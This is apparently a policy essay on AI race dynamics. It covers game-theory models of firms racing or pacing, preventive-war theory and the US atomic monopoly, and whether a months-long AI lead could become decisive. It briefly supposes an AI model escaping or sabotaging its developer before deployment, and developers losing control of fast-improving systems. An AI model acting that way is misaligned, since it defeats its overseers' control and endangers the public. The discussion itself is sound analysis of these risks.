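Fudenberg and Koh also found that faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because it raises the safe level of capability and firms that stay on the threshold give up less growth. A lower hazard above the threshold has the opposite effect, because firms have less to fear from overshooting. Safety work that only makes an unsafe level of capability less deadly may therefore encourage firms to go there, which resembles the problem in Stafford and colleagues' draft.

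### Hidden progress

Each firm can keep the other pacing by threatening to race. Each stays on the threshold until it sees the other speed up, then starts racing. This works only if each firm can see the other's progress, which can be hard because AI companies often use models internally before releasing them.

Fudenberg and Koh therefore added a fixed delay, L, between developing a model and deploying it. The model starts to earn money and create danger only when it is deployed, which is also when the rival first sees it. A firm that secretly speeds up can race for a time L before its rival responds, and gains a lead of (1 − g)L. The rival can then race too, but the cheater keeps its lead unless the rival goes faster.

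How much delay the firms can tolerate depends heavily on the hazard. In the example with α = 0.5 and r = 0.3, they can sustain pacing with a delay of up to about 22 months if the hazard is 15 per cent a year. At 11 per cent they can tolerate only four months, because racing together is then almost as good as pacing, and even a small secret lead is tempting. Above the upper limit of 25 per cent, they can sustain pacing with any delay.

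In the catch-up model, a company could lengthen its private lead over copiers by delaying release, with little downside. But that secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to believe that the company has slowed down. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting outside evaluators such as METR, which tests AI models, work inside the companies.

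The assumption that a model is harmless until deployment probably makes secret racing look too attractive. A model might escape or sabotage its developer's work before any customer uses it. A firm would then face this danger as soon as it began to cheat, before earning anything from the new model.

### Stopping for good

Two months earlier, the same economists had studied firms that can't restart after stopping (Fudenberg and Koh 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). They also assumed that the danger comes from advancing the technology, not from using what already exists. This would be true if crossing some unknown level of capability caused a disaster. In the model, once both firms stop, they are safe and keep earning.

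If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the hazard equals its proportional gain from advancing while its rival stands still. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and want to stop too. With the same exponential profits as before, both stop when the hazard reaches α. A firm whose rival had never left the starting point would also stop there, so competition adds no danger in this case.

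The result changes if news of a stop arrives late. The firm that stops falls behind while its rival, not knowing, continues to endanger both. Let ω be the rate at which such news arrives, so that the average delay is 1/ω. If the hazard is a constant λ, larger than α, racing until disaster can be an equilibrium when ω is below

ω̄ = rα / (λ − α + β).

In Fudenberg and Koh's example, where r is 0.1, α is 0.5, β is 0.25 and λ is 1, firms race forever only if news takes more than 15 periods to arrive on average. If λ were 0.6, a delay of seven periods would be enough, so firms need faster news to avoid racing forever when the danger is less extreme. Even with faster news, each firm would rather stop after its rival than before it, so both may go somewhat too far. The expected overshoot is small when news travels very quickly.

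Trust matters as well as speed. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be of a kind that never stops, whatever happens. With an average delay of two periods and λ = 1, the result depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational:

- Below about 9 per cent, every equilibrium ends in disaster because both firms race forever.
- Between about 9 and 17 per cent, rational firms may all stop at once or never stop.
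- Above about 17 per cent, a firm has reason to stop first if its rival seems likely to hold out. The chance that two rational firms race forever is then limited, and at 50 per cent trust it is at most about 4 per cent.

These percentages are low because the hazard is so high, with a 63 per cent chance of disaster within one period. If λ were 0.6, the middle zone would disappear and firms would need about 38 per cent trust to avoid certain disaster. An official who is sure that China will never slow down has no trust in this sense, and that belief is enough to make racing look sensible, whether or not the American lead is shrinking.

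Faster news of whether a rival has stopped can also make matters worse. At about 8 per cent trust in the original example, rational firms can stop together if the news is delayed by more than about 2.3 periods on average. With a shorter delay, each firm would rather keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. If both wait, neither stops. It becomes worthwhile for a firm to stop first only when the delay falls below about 0.6 periods. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore undo a fragile agreement to stop on a fixed date, although much better monitoring would help.

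Fudenberg and Koh also considered a danger that persists after everyone stops. Firms then face the existing danger whether or not they stop, so only its growth gives them a reason to stop. Firms that already face severe danger have less to lose and may race for longer. Anyone using these models has to decide whether the danger of advanced AI comes mainly from building it or also from having it.

### How far the assumptions hold

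In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms are equally fast and learn nothing from each other's AI models. If real followers depend on copying the leader, the leader loses less by pausing than it does in their model. On the other hand, a pause by two companies may achieve little if a third continues. Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument for stopping when firms can observe each other instantly works with any number of firms. However, each additional company is one more that the others have to observe and trust.

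A leader may have something to offer weaker followers. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a leading state that shares other technical discoveries with a follower in return for its agreement not to pursue a dangerous technology. When the rewards of being ahead are high, the deal works only for some sizes of gap between the two states.

The firms in the example also agree on the hazard and know exactly where the safety threshold is, whereas real AI developers disagree widely about both. If one firm thought the hazard was 5 per cent a year and the other thought it was 15, the optimistic firm would race. The worried firm would then have to race too, although it would have preferred an agreement, because a 15 per cent hazard is too low to make slowing down alone worthwhile. A shared and credible estimate of the danger might therefore help developers pace themselves as much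 as better monitoring would.

Finally, these firms value survival only because a disaster would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that cared about any of society's losses would find it easier to pace. At a hazard just below 10 per cent a year, both firms in the example are better off racing, even though the chance of a disaster within seven years is about one half. A public that doesn't share in the profits would presumably want them to slow down at a far lower hazard.

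## Why a declining leader may strike, and the American atomic monopoly

The companies in those models can race, slow down or stop, but they can't disable a rival. A state can try to, and political scientists have long asked when a state that expects to lose its lead has reason to attack before that happens. Their work is the closest thing to a theory behind the act-now claim, but it is about governments and depends on there being no court that can hold them to an agreement. Companies can often go to court to hold a competitor to one.

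### Two reasons to strike first

A state attacks preemptively because it thinks its opponent is about to attack. It takes preventive action because it expects to be weaker later, even if nobody is planning to attack it now. In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), the political scientist Jack Levy gave Israel's 1967 attack on Egyptian airfields as an example of preemption and its 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example of prevention.

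*Preventive War* (Levy, 2011) explains that a government that preempts would rather avoid war but feels it has no choice. A government with a preventive motive wants war now because it fears a later war on worse terms, though it may still prefer that the other side start the fighting. In 1914 German leaders wanted to stop Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first.

Levy expected the preventive motive to be strongest when a state is losing power quickly and its leaders expect it to end up far behind, think a later war is likely, and believe they can win now with acceptable losses.

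### Why the two sides may not reach a deal

War destroys things that both sides could have shared, so there is always some peaceful division that would leave both better off than fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments would ever fight if that is true. One of his answers was that a rising state can promise to be generous later, but nobody can enforce the promise once the state is stronger and has reason to demand more. The declining state may therefore strike to avoid the peace terms it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked.

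A simple version uses two states that divide a prize, such as influence over a region, worth 1 a year forever. The declining state would win a war this year with probability p, and from next year with the lower probability q. The winner takes the whole prize for good, but the war costs each side an amount c every year from then on. A benefit one year away is worth d times as much as the same benefit now. Fighting now is therefore worth

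(p − c) / (1 − d)

to the declining state. If it waits, the most the rising state can offer is the entire prize for this year. From next year, the rising state can push it down to q − c a year, which is exactly what it would get by fighting then. Waiting is worth at most

1 + d(q − c) / (1 − d).

The declining state fights if the first value is larger, which simplifies to

p − dq > (1 − d)(1 + c).

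If d = 0.9, c = 0.1 and p = 0.8, fighting now is worth 7. If the state's chance of winning is about to fall from 0.8 to 0.78, waiting can be worth up to 7.12, so a deal is possible. If that chance is about to fall to 0.75, waiting is worth at most 6.85, so the state attacks.

Both sides would do better with a permanent agreement. If the declining state got 80 per cent of the prize every year, its share would be worth 8 instead of 7, and the rising state's would be worth 2 instead of 1. But from next year the rising state could cut the declining state's share to 65 per cent without provoking a war. Both governments know this from the start, so the agreement is worthless even though neither has misjudged the other.

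The exact threshold depends on who sets the terms later. In the example the rising state does, so it keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. In Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the declining state makes the offers, so it keeps those savings and has less to fear from decline. With the same p and d, and a war that destroys a tenth of the prize, it attacks only if q is below about 0.65. The difference is even larger for states that care almost as much about the distant future as about today. Nearly any lasting decline would make them fight if the rising state set the terms, but in Powell's version their chance of winning would have to drop by more than 11 percentage points. The theory explains why decline can lead to war, but a government can't use it to work out how much decline is too much.

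Powell also found that in both preventive and preemptive wars, bargaining fails when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting. A state that negotiates instead of attacking gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which amounts to a sudden loss of strength. If war destroys a tenth of the prize, even very patient states can't keep the peace when attacking first, rather than being attacked, raises a state's chance of winning by more than about 11 percentage points.

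The rising state can sometimes prevent the war by giving up part of its new strength, because it then has less to exploit later and its promises are easier to believe. Fearon thought this might explain the European diplomatic custom that a state that gained territory should let its rivals gain some too.

### Why speed matters more than the size of the lead

In the example, a drop from 0.8 to 0.75 in one year is enough to cause a war, because the rising state can't compensate the declining state even by giving up the whole of the first year's prize. If the chance of winning instead falls by 3 points a year for ten years, from 0.8 to 0.5, the total loss is six times as large, but there is no year in which the declining state does better by fighting. Each year the rising state can compensate it for the next small loss. This compensation is largest at first, about 97 per cent of the first year's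 prize.

The drop in one year that makes the state fight is

(1 − d)(1 + c − p) / d,

which is about 3.3 points in the example. A state with a 95 per cent chance of winning, now and in every later year, has no reason to attack however large its lead is. Levy similarly thought that an enormous military advantage weakens the motive, because a weak but growing opponent poses no immediate threat.

Levy gives two reasons why the speed of a rival's rise matters. Governments don't know how far a rival will rise, so they take a fast rise as a sign of a large one. A fast rise also leaves them less time to build up arms, find allies or reach an agreement. If an AI lead gave a state a military advantage, losing that lead to followers within months would count as a fast decline.

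The current balance of power still matters, because an attack has to be worth its cost. If the chance of winning now is 0.6 instead of 0.8, and the cost of war is 0.3 instead of 0.1, the drop needed for war rises from 3.3 points to 7.8 points. Many of the arguments about the atomic bomb were about the chance of winning and the cost of war.

### How long Americans expected the monopoly to last

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and was the only country with one for the next four years. Most American officials expected to lose this monopoly, though they disagreed about when.

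The scientists who had worked on the bomb gave some of the shortest estimates of how long other countries would need to build one. *The Cold War & Its Origins, 1917–1960* quotes a 1945 statement from those at the University of Chicago, who thought that even countries with fewer resources than the United States could do it within two to five years. They argued that no fundamental secrets remained. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

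The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. The bomb closely followed an American design that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed to Soviet agents. This theft shortened the American lead, although Soviet engineers still had to build an entire nuclear industry.

The American stockpile kept growing after the United States lost its monopoly. It held nine bombs in mid-1946, 50 in mid-1948, almost 300 in mid-1950 and more than 1,000 in mid-1953, according to figures the government later released. The Soviet stockpile was far smaller throughout, so the capability gap, measured in bombs, was widening. In 1950 TIME's *Background For War* argued that the United States would probably keep producing more bombs each month than the Soviet Union, but that having more would mean little once both countries had enough to do decisive damage. It concluded that America's effective superiority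 "will never be greater than at present". It listed this as an argument for preventive war and also gave the arguments against such a war.

### Who argued for war

Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, traces much of the support for attacking first to the theory of strategic bombing. Air force officers thought no defence could stop every bomber, so the only reliable protection was to destroy the enemy's bombers and factories before the enemy could use them.

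General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College from 1947, taught a version of this. He had been the main author of a report on the bombing of Japan which argued that an enemy committed an act of war simply by building a force intended to eventually destroy America. By that definition, an attack on the Soviet Union would count as self-defence. Admiral Ralph Ofstie advocated preventive war with atomic weapons in a classified memo and hinted that he would be willing to use biological ones too.

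The idea reached the president in 1947, in the report of a board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini in the Pacific. The board, led by Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted the United States to revise its "traditional attitudes toward what constitutes acts of aggression" so that it could act before an enemy did serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, agreed that the president should consider this. They bracketed the relevant paragraphs for him and acknowledged that the decision was political.

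Gentile counts all this as support for preventive war, but he defines the term broadly. A plan to destroy bombers about to take off is preemptive in Levy's sense, and parts of the Bikini report can be read that way. Anderson's argument was preventive, because he would have attacked a country for building up its forces.

Some civilians also made the case for preventive war. *Historical Trends on Preemption* names the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill among those whose logic pointed to a war with Stalin while the monopoly lasted, on the view that an early war would have stopped Hitler. The most prominent American politician to argue for preventive war openly was Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy. In August 1950, two months into the Korean War, he told an audience in Boston that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". *What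 Are We Waiting For* describes considerable public support for preventive war in 1950 and 1951 and connects it with a belief that atomic bombs would guarantee victory.

Historians disagree about how seriously American officials took the idea of preventive war. *Historical Trends on Preemption* concludes that the proposal never got a serious hearing. The historian Marc Trachtenberg examined the years from 1949 to 1954 in his article "A 'Wasting Asset'" (1988). According to a review discussion published by H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for historians of international relations, he argues that the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger during the Cold War than many scholars think. Surviving memos and briefings support him on how widely officials discussed the idea. But no president adopted it, so the two views may differ mostly about what counts as a serious hearing.

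### How presidents answered

Harry Truman's government disowned Matthews's speech, but Matthews kept his post for almost another year. Soon after the speech, Anderson told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases within a week if someone gave him the order. The head of the air force removed Anderson from the Air War College. Truman later wrote in his memoirs, as Gentile quotes them, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

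Truman's government had already privately considered attacking the Soviet Union. On 31 January 1950 Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb and ordered a review of national strategy. A team led by Paul Nitze, a State Department official, wrote the review, known as NSC-68, between February and April, as the chapter *NSC-68* in the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior* recounts. The team expected the Soviet Union to have about 200 bombs by 1954 and thought that year would be especially dangerous. It considered an American attack before then but rejected it, reasoning that an atomic attack alone probably would not make the Soviet government surrender, that Soviet forces could still take over most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack morally repugnant.

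NSC-68 instead recommended a rapid military build-up, a national form of the keep-moving claim. The build-up worked in the sense that the American stockpile grew about fourfold in three years. Trachtenberg thinks American policy became more assertive as the build-up took effect, for instance about widening the war in Korea. The lead therefore helped the United States in bargaining, even without an attack.

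The lead in hydrogen bombs was also short. The United States tested its first one in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a less advanced device nine months later and a fully comparable design in November 1955.

Dwight Eisenhower took preventive war more seriously than his public statements suggest. In September 1953 he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of continuing the contest indefinitely might drive the country to war or dictatorship. In that case, he thought, the government would have to consider whether its duty to future generations was to start a war at the best moment. Powell similarly argues that a state may prefer to fight if deterring an enemy forever costs more than trying to remove the threat, even if the balance of power isn't shifting.

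Eisenhower eventually decided against preventive war. He told reporters in August 1954 that it was an impossibility, and by early 1955 his government's basic security policy explicitly rejected both preventive war and attempts to provoke war.

### Why the United States held back

The United States couldn't have done much with its atomic monopoly in the first years, because it had too few bombs to win a war. It didn't have several hundred until the monopoly was over. In May 1949 a committee of officers produced the Harmon Report, which estimated the effect of atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities. According to Gentile, the report found that the attacks would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but would not defeat the Soviet Union and might unite its people behind the government.

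The Soviet army was the other military obstacle. American studies from the time assumed that it could quickly overrun much of Western Europe, so an American attack would have exposed the countries America wanted to protect to invasion. The United States also needed other countries' help. Its early war plans relied on bomber bases in Britain, Egypt and India, and from 1948 its planners hoped to hold the Soviet army at the Rhine with their European allies. Allied governments might have refused to join a war that the United States had started.

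Officials also thought they had more time than they did. In July 1949, the CIA's estimate implied that the monopoly would last almost four more years. The theory predicts less pressure to attack when decline seems slow, so the date American leaders expected matters more here than the actual one. An accurate forecast might have strengthened the case for war, or it might equally have led the government to start its build-up earlier.

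*Historical Trends on Preemption* says the most important reason was probably moral aversion to starting a war. It also gives some weight to the diplomat George Kennan's view that Stalin was much less reckless than Hitler. Public support for preventive war shows this aversion was far from universal, but Truman and the writers of NSC-68 clearly felt it or expected voters to feel it.

The years after 1950 provide a partial test of these explanations. If a shortage of bombs had been the main obstacle, pressure for an attack should have prevailed as the stockpile passed several hundred and then 1,000, while the Soviet Union still had few ways to reach American cities, but it didn't. This supports the moral and political reasons but doesn't settle the matter, because Soviet forces could still have devastated Europe and the Soviet Union now had bombs of its own.

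The case fits the theory fairly well if American leaders believed that victory was doubtful and that losses would be enormous. It is harder to use as evidence, because those beliefs would have discouraged war whatever the motive. But it does refute the simplest act-now claim, that a leader that expects to lose a powerful advantage will or must use it. The United States lost its monopoly without using it against the Soviet Union, and kept a large superiority for years afterwards.

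### What other declining powers have done

The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Levy can't think of a case in which the preventive motive alone was enough to cause a war, but it clearly contributed to some, including Japan's attacks on Russia in 1904 and on the United States in 1941. The 1941 attack is unusual because weaker states rarely attack stronger ones for preventive reasons.

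Many declining leaders did not attack. Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not strike China's nuclear programme before China got the bomb, even though it had already seen the Soviet Union get one. In 2017 the political scientist Graham Allison counted 16 cases over five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, of which 12 ended in war. These figures don't show how often declining powers attack, because they include wars that the rising power started and because other scholars dispute his choice of cases.

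Whether a declining state strikes may depend on its type of government. Randall Schweller argued in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) that authoritarian states losing their lead have usually preferred preventive war, while no democracy has ever started one. Levy considers this too strong. Israel, a democracy, started the Sinai War of 1956 partly because a large arms sale was about to strengthen Egypt, although he thinks other causes mattered too. He finds it plausible that democracies are more reluctant, partly because an elected leader who starts a war faces the political consequences immediately, while the consequences of waiting may fall on a successor. But people tend to take larger risks to avoid losses than to make gains, which could make war more tempting to a leader who expects only decline.

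Deciding whether to strike a single programme preventively is different from deciding whether to start a full-scale war. Levy thinks the appeal of such a strike depends on how the target is likely to respond, how much damage the strike would do and how soon the target could rebuild. If the target could rebuild within a few years, the strike may not delay the programme long enough to justify the risk.

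Statistical studies can't yet reliably estimate how often declining powers attack. They usually rely on measures of power such as the size of armies, economies and populations, which change gradually. Levy points out that several of the shifts that alarmed governments most were sudden, such as an arms sale, a finished railway or a nuclear programme, and these measures don't capture them.

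## Whether a lead of months can support a decisive move

The American atomic monopoly lasted four years, but the AI leads that researchers measured in 2026 were mostly between four and eight months. Those who argue that a leader should act at once therefore have to explain what it could do in a few months that would still matter after its rivals caught up.

### What counts as decisive

The most demanding standard is a decisive strategic advantage, which Nick Bostrom defined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as an advantage large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The definition doesn't specify how many months or points ahead the holder must be. The holder could be a company, a state or an AI system that nobody controls.

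Bostrom gave several reasons to expect that a very fast rise in AI capability would give one project a decisive advantage. In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online discussion of his argument, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Bostrom about very fast changes but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. One example in the discussion was a team with a $1 billion budget that AI made 10,000 times as productive. The team would be worth $10 trillion, which Christiano called a modest fraction of world output. At 1,000 times, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. A superpower starts with a far larger share of the world economy and would need a much smaller productivity gain, so the case for acting at once is more plausible for the United States or China than for a single company.

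Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, used historical cases to argue that one project could gain a decisive advantage even if AI improved gradually. He later added that he had found a big mistake in his argument, so the paper gives little support to the claim that a leader should act now.

Being much stronger than an opponent may not be enough. Mateusz points out that the United States failed to get its way in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being more powerful by every measure. He also describes advantages that fall short of Bostrom's standard, such as being sure of winning a war but only with heavy losses, or being able to get better terms in negotiations but not to dictate them.

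### The possible moves

People who discuss using an AI lead mostly have five moves in mind, with very different requirements.

| Move | Time | Hardware | Political consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercing a rival | Long enough to prove the advantage and negotiate | Weapons that could overcome the rival's nuclear forces | A government willing to threaten war |
| Disabling a rival's AI programme | Short, but again each time the rival rebuilds | Cyber tools or missiles, which major powers already have | A government willing to risk nuclear war |
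| Deploying AI in the armed forces | Years at the usual pace | Drones, sensors and computers that work without the internet | Budgets, legal authority and willing suppliers |
| Deploying AI across the economy | Years or decades | Very large numbers of chips, data centres and power stations | Regulators, investors and voters |
| Handing AI research to AI systems | Possibly months | Mostly chips the developer already has | The developer's own managers |

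Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to coercion. Some analysts worry that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make a missile defence that lets nothing through. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the political scientist James Fearon's reply that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the available countermeasures. Arbel and Tokson add that many of China's nuclear systems aren't on a network, which makes them hard to disrupt with cyberattacks. Whoever holds the lead would still have to use their better AI model to design, build and test something that could threaten those weapons.

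The Cipher Brief's opinion article *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model* calls a lead of three to six months "effectively meaningless" in military terms because armed forces take years to absorb AI. It also points out that most military AI systems need an internet connection, which an enemy would try to cut. A country that trails in AI development could therefore be ahead on the battlefield if it puts ordinary models into service faster.

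The same article shows that consent can be hard to get even within the leading country. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon but refused to lift its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. If a company owns the leading model, the government can't assume it can use the country's lead.

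Of the possible moves, handing research to AI systems takes the least time and needs the fewest people to agree. It doesn't defeat any rival, but it might turn a small lead into one large enough to make the other moves possible. Most versions of the claim that a shrinking AI lead is a reason to act at once depend on that possibility.

### What four months could contain

The argument for hurrying requires a lead that is large enough to decide the contest but about to disappear, and those two conditions are in tension. Accepting that a lead of months isn't decisive resolves the tension but removes the reason to hurry. The alternative is to argue that AI-run research will fit much more progress into each month, so that a lead of months could be decisive.

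One way to measure AI capability is by the length of the tasks a system can complete, counted in the time they would take a skilled person. Suppose this length doubles every four months and the leader is four months ahead. If the follower's system can complete tasks that take a person a day, the leader's can complete tasks that take two days. This advantage could win a lot of customers, but it is nowhere near enough for world domination.

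Now suppose that the leader's system has just become good enough to take over AI research, and that progress becomes five times as fast. Over the next four months, the leader gains five doublings. The follower gains one, which brings it to the level where the leader started. In general, if the time lead is T months, the normal doubling time is D months and research runs m times as fast, the leader's system can handle tasks longer by a factor of

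2^(mT/D).

If T and D are both four and m is five, this is 2⁵, or 32. When the follower's system can complete tasks that would take a person one working day, the leader's can complete tasks that would take 32.

The follower has now reached the level at which AI can take over research, so it speeds up as well. If it repeats each of the leader's steps four months later, the leader's advantage stays at a factor of 32 for as long as progress stays fast. The leader then has no deadline for acting unless progress is about to slow down or the follower is about to shorten the delay. If the leader's progress returned to its old pace, the factor would fall from 32 to 2 within four months.

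Faster research doesn't change how soon the follower can start on the same projects, because its system can design anything the leader's can four months later. If a weapon takes three years to build, both countries will have it at nearly the same time unless AI also speeds up factories, testing and government decisions. An army also doesn't become 32 times as strong because its country's AI system can handle tasks 32 times as long.

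### Whether the time lead would hold

The factor of 32 holds only if the follower stays four months behind while research speeds up. If the lead fell to two months, the factor would be 5.7. If it fell to 24 days, the factor would be 2, as it was before the acceleration.

In an undated forum post, Whitfill gives a reason to expect a shorter delay. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7, and GPT-7 to build GPT-8. A follower with access to GPT-8 could use it to build GPT-9 without paying to develop GPT-7 and GPT-8. Commenters replied that the leader could keep its best models for internal use and sell weaker ones, or limit how much outsiders can use its models. That would stop a follower from using the leader's best system to do AI research, but one commenter thought somebody would probably steal the weights.

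The catch-up model favours the factor of 32 against a pure copier, unless AI speeds up copying as well as research.

Another question is how much faster AI-run research would be. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report by Sytsma (2026), uses an estimate by Eth and Davidson. They find that recent improvements in AI software have been worth about as much as doubling computing power every six months, and think that automating the research could plausibly make software improve three to six times as fast. The example's fivefold speed-up falls within that range, but the range is a projection.

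The evidence that such an acceleration has begun is mostly indirect. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages are arguably visible because AI coding agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering. They also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, more than half of whom gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The survey is good evidence that the idea isn't fringe, but the experts were guessing about conditions none of them had seen.

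Public measurements don't show a speed-up of that size. A fivefold acceleration would raise the frontier on Epoch AI's index by about 70 points a year instead of the recent 14. Coding agents may well be helping to maintain the current pace, and a developer could be moving faster with models it hasn't released. But it would struggle to hide a fivefold acceleration for long if it wanted to sell the results.

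Sceptics expect other limits to slow progress. Arbel and Tokson point to shortages of power and industrial capacity, and to the diminishing returns that are normal in research. They expect followers to catch up soon after the followers' own systems start improving themselves, unless self-improvement produces exponential growth. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are less sure, and accept that each generation of AI could find more efficient ways to train the next, which might get around the diminishing returns from more chips and data.

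### Leads that compound

A lead could also grow because its holder earns more from AI and reinvests the money. Sytsma uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that reinforces itself until no realistic policy would let the follower restore the balance. The term refers to income, and he doesn't claim that a richer country could force others to obey it.

His model has two economies and follows the gaps between them in AI technology, in how widely they use AI and in hardware. The main idea is visible without the hardware. Let x be the technology gap and z the gap in use. The gaps shrink at rates a and b as the follower catches up, but wider use improves the technology with strength β, and better technology encourages wider use with strength ρ:

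dx/dt = βz − ax

dz/dt = ρx − bz.

If x stayed fixed, z would settle at ρx/b. The technology gap would then change at the rate (βρ/b − a)x, which is positive when

βρ > ab.

In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, a and b are 0.2 while β and ρ are 0.9. Since βρ is 0.81 and ab is 0.04, a small lead grows even though knowledge spreads quickly. In another, a and b are 0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. Here βρ is 0.005 and ab is 0.0625, so the lead fades. Both cases also include limits on hardware. If better AI directly speeds up AI research, a can be negative, and the technology gap then grows without help from wider use.

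Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader began with a head start of between three months and two years. The table shows how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's.

| Head start | If investment responds quickly | If investment responds slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
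| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

Sytsma chose the ranges to cover many possibilities, so these figures aren't probabilities of what will happen, though they seem to support people who think a few months matter enormously. Different ranges could change the figures a great deal. Sytsma assumed in about five-eighths of the runs that a technology gap feeds itself, and those runs produced 96 per cent of the 100-fold gaps. The totals imply that roughly 78 per cent of the runs with this assumption reached a 100-fold gap, against about 5 per cent of the rest. The result therefore depends mainly on whether self-improvement favours the leader, which supporters and sceptics already dispute.

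A compounding lead also takes a long time to become decisive. Sytsma's newsletter post, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, reports that the median time to a 100-fold gap was 14.5 years without self-improvement and about ten years with it, though a few runs with self-improvement took only three. A leader in this position has little reason to take drastic action in the first few months, since its advantage grows every year.

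The follower has more reason to hurry. Sytsma modelled a follower that waited until the leader's income was five times its own, then restricted the leader's access to chips and slowed its research and hardware growth. The strongest version prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 per cent of the cases without self-improvement, but in only 12 per cent of those with it. Acting earlier worked better. The model contains no armies, alliances or loss of control over AI, and it assumes that AI can replace human workers completely, so these percentages are useful mainly for comparing policies.

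### Making a temporary lead permanent

Arbel and Tokson take the position least favourable to acting at once. They argue that military competition in AI has no finish line, so a temporary lead brings only small rewards. A country could "win" for good only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening annihilation so convincingly that the rival submitted permanently. Ending the rival's research would take widespread destruction followed by continual monitoring. They regard such an attack on a peaceful competitor as a moral abomination, and they think officials who talk about winning should tell the public if this is what they mean.

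This argument is strong if progress is steady, because followers soon get whatever the leader used. But a country can probably gain more by bargaining while it is ahead than the argument implies. After the May 2026 summit in Beijing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was willing to talk seriously about AI "because we are in the lead", The Cipher Brief reported. He had an interest in saying so, but a temporary lead could plausibly produce an agreement that outlasts it. The leader would gain much less from such an agreement than from domination, and wouldn't have to disable anyone to get it.

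Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether any single improvement in AI would be decisive. In their example, a country at capability level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. The leader would have to prevent theft and sabotage for long enough to build the larger lead, and they doubt it could.

An intelligence explosion could widen a lead of months enough to make it decisive, as some people expect, but the same speed might leave nobody able to use that lead. The leader gains a decisive advantage only if it still controls its AI systems, and very fast, hurried development makes that less likely. How much this risk matters depends on how hard such systems are to control, and experts disagree widely about that.

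Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their case against racing with a simple two-country game. Each country gets 3 points if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, because a country whose rival holds back does equally well either way. But racing is never worse in this game, and it is better if the rival races. Their case therefore depends on a country being able to influence its rival. They think holding back makes the rival less likely to race, and they don't take a position on what to do if the rival is certain to race regardless.

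Rendall and colleagues, including both of these authors, apply similar doubts to Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan. He seemed to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then intimidate China into accepting American safety rules or overthrow its government without unacceptable losses. They call this "a tall order". They add that an American monopoly could also help a dictator take power in the United States, which gives Americans a reason to refuse consent even if they trust the present government.

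### The follower's answer

A follower that expects the leader to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to interfere before that happens, like the declining state in the theory of preventive war. This reason grows stronger the more convincingly the leader's officials argue that their country must use its lead.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence they call mutually assured AI malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutually assured destruction. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, each major power would threaten to derail any rival project aimed at superintelligence, through covert sabotage and cyberattacks or, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. Since every government would expect its own project to fail, none would try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this would demand less of a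 state than racing and be more likely to protect it.

Sabotage might not work well enough for the threat to be credible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that few cyberattacks have done severe, targeted damage, even in wars between countries that are good at them. The best-funded AI projects may also become much harder to attack, partly because AI systems can find and fix the projects' weaknesses. Missiles would then be the only threat left, and a government might fire them at the wrong data centre because it misjudged what a rival was training there.

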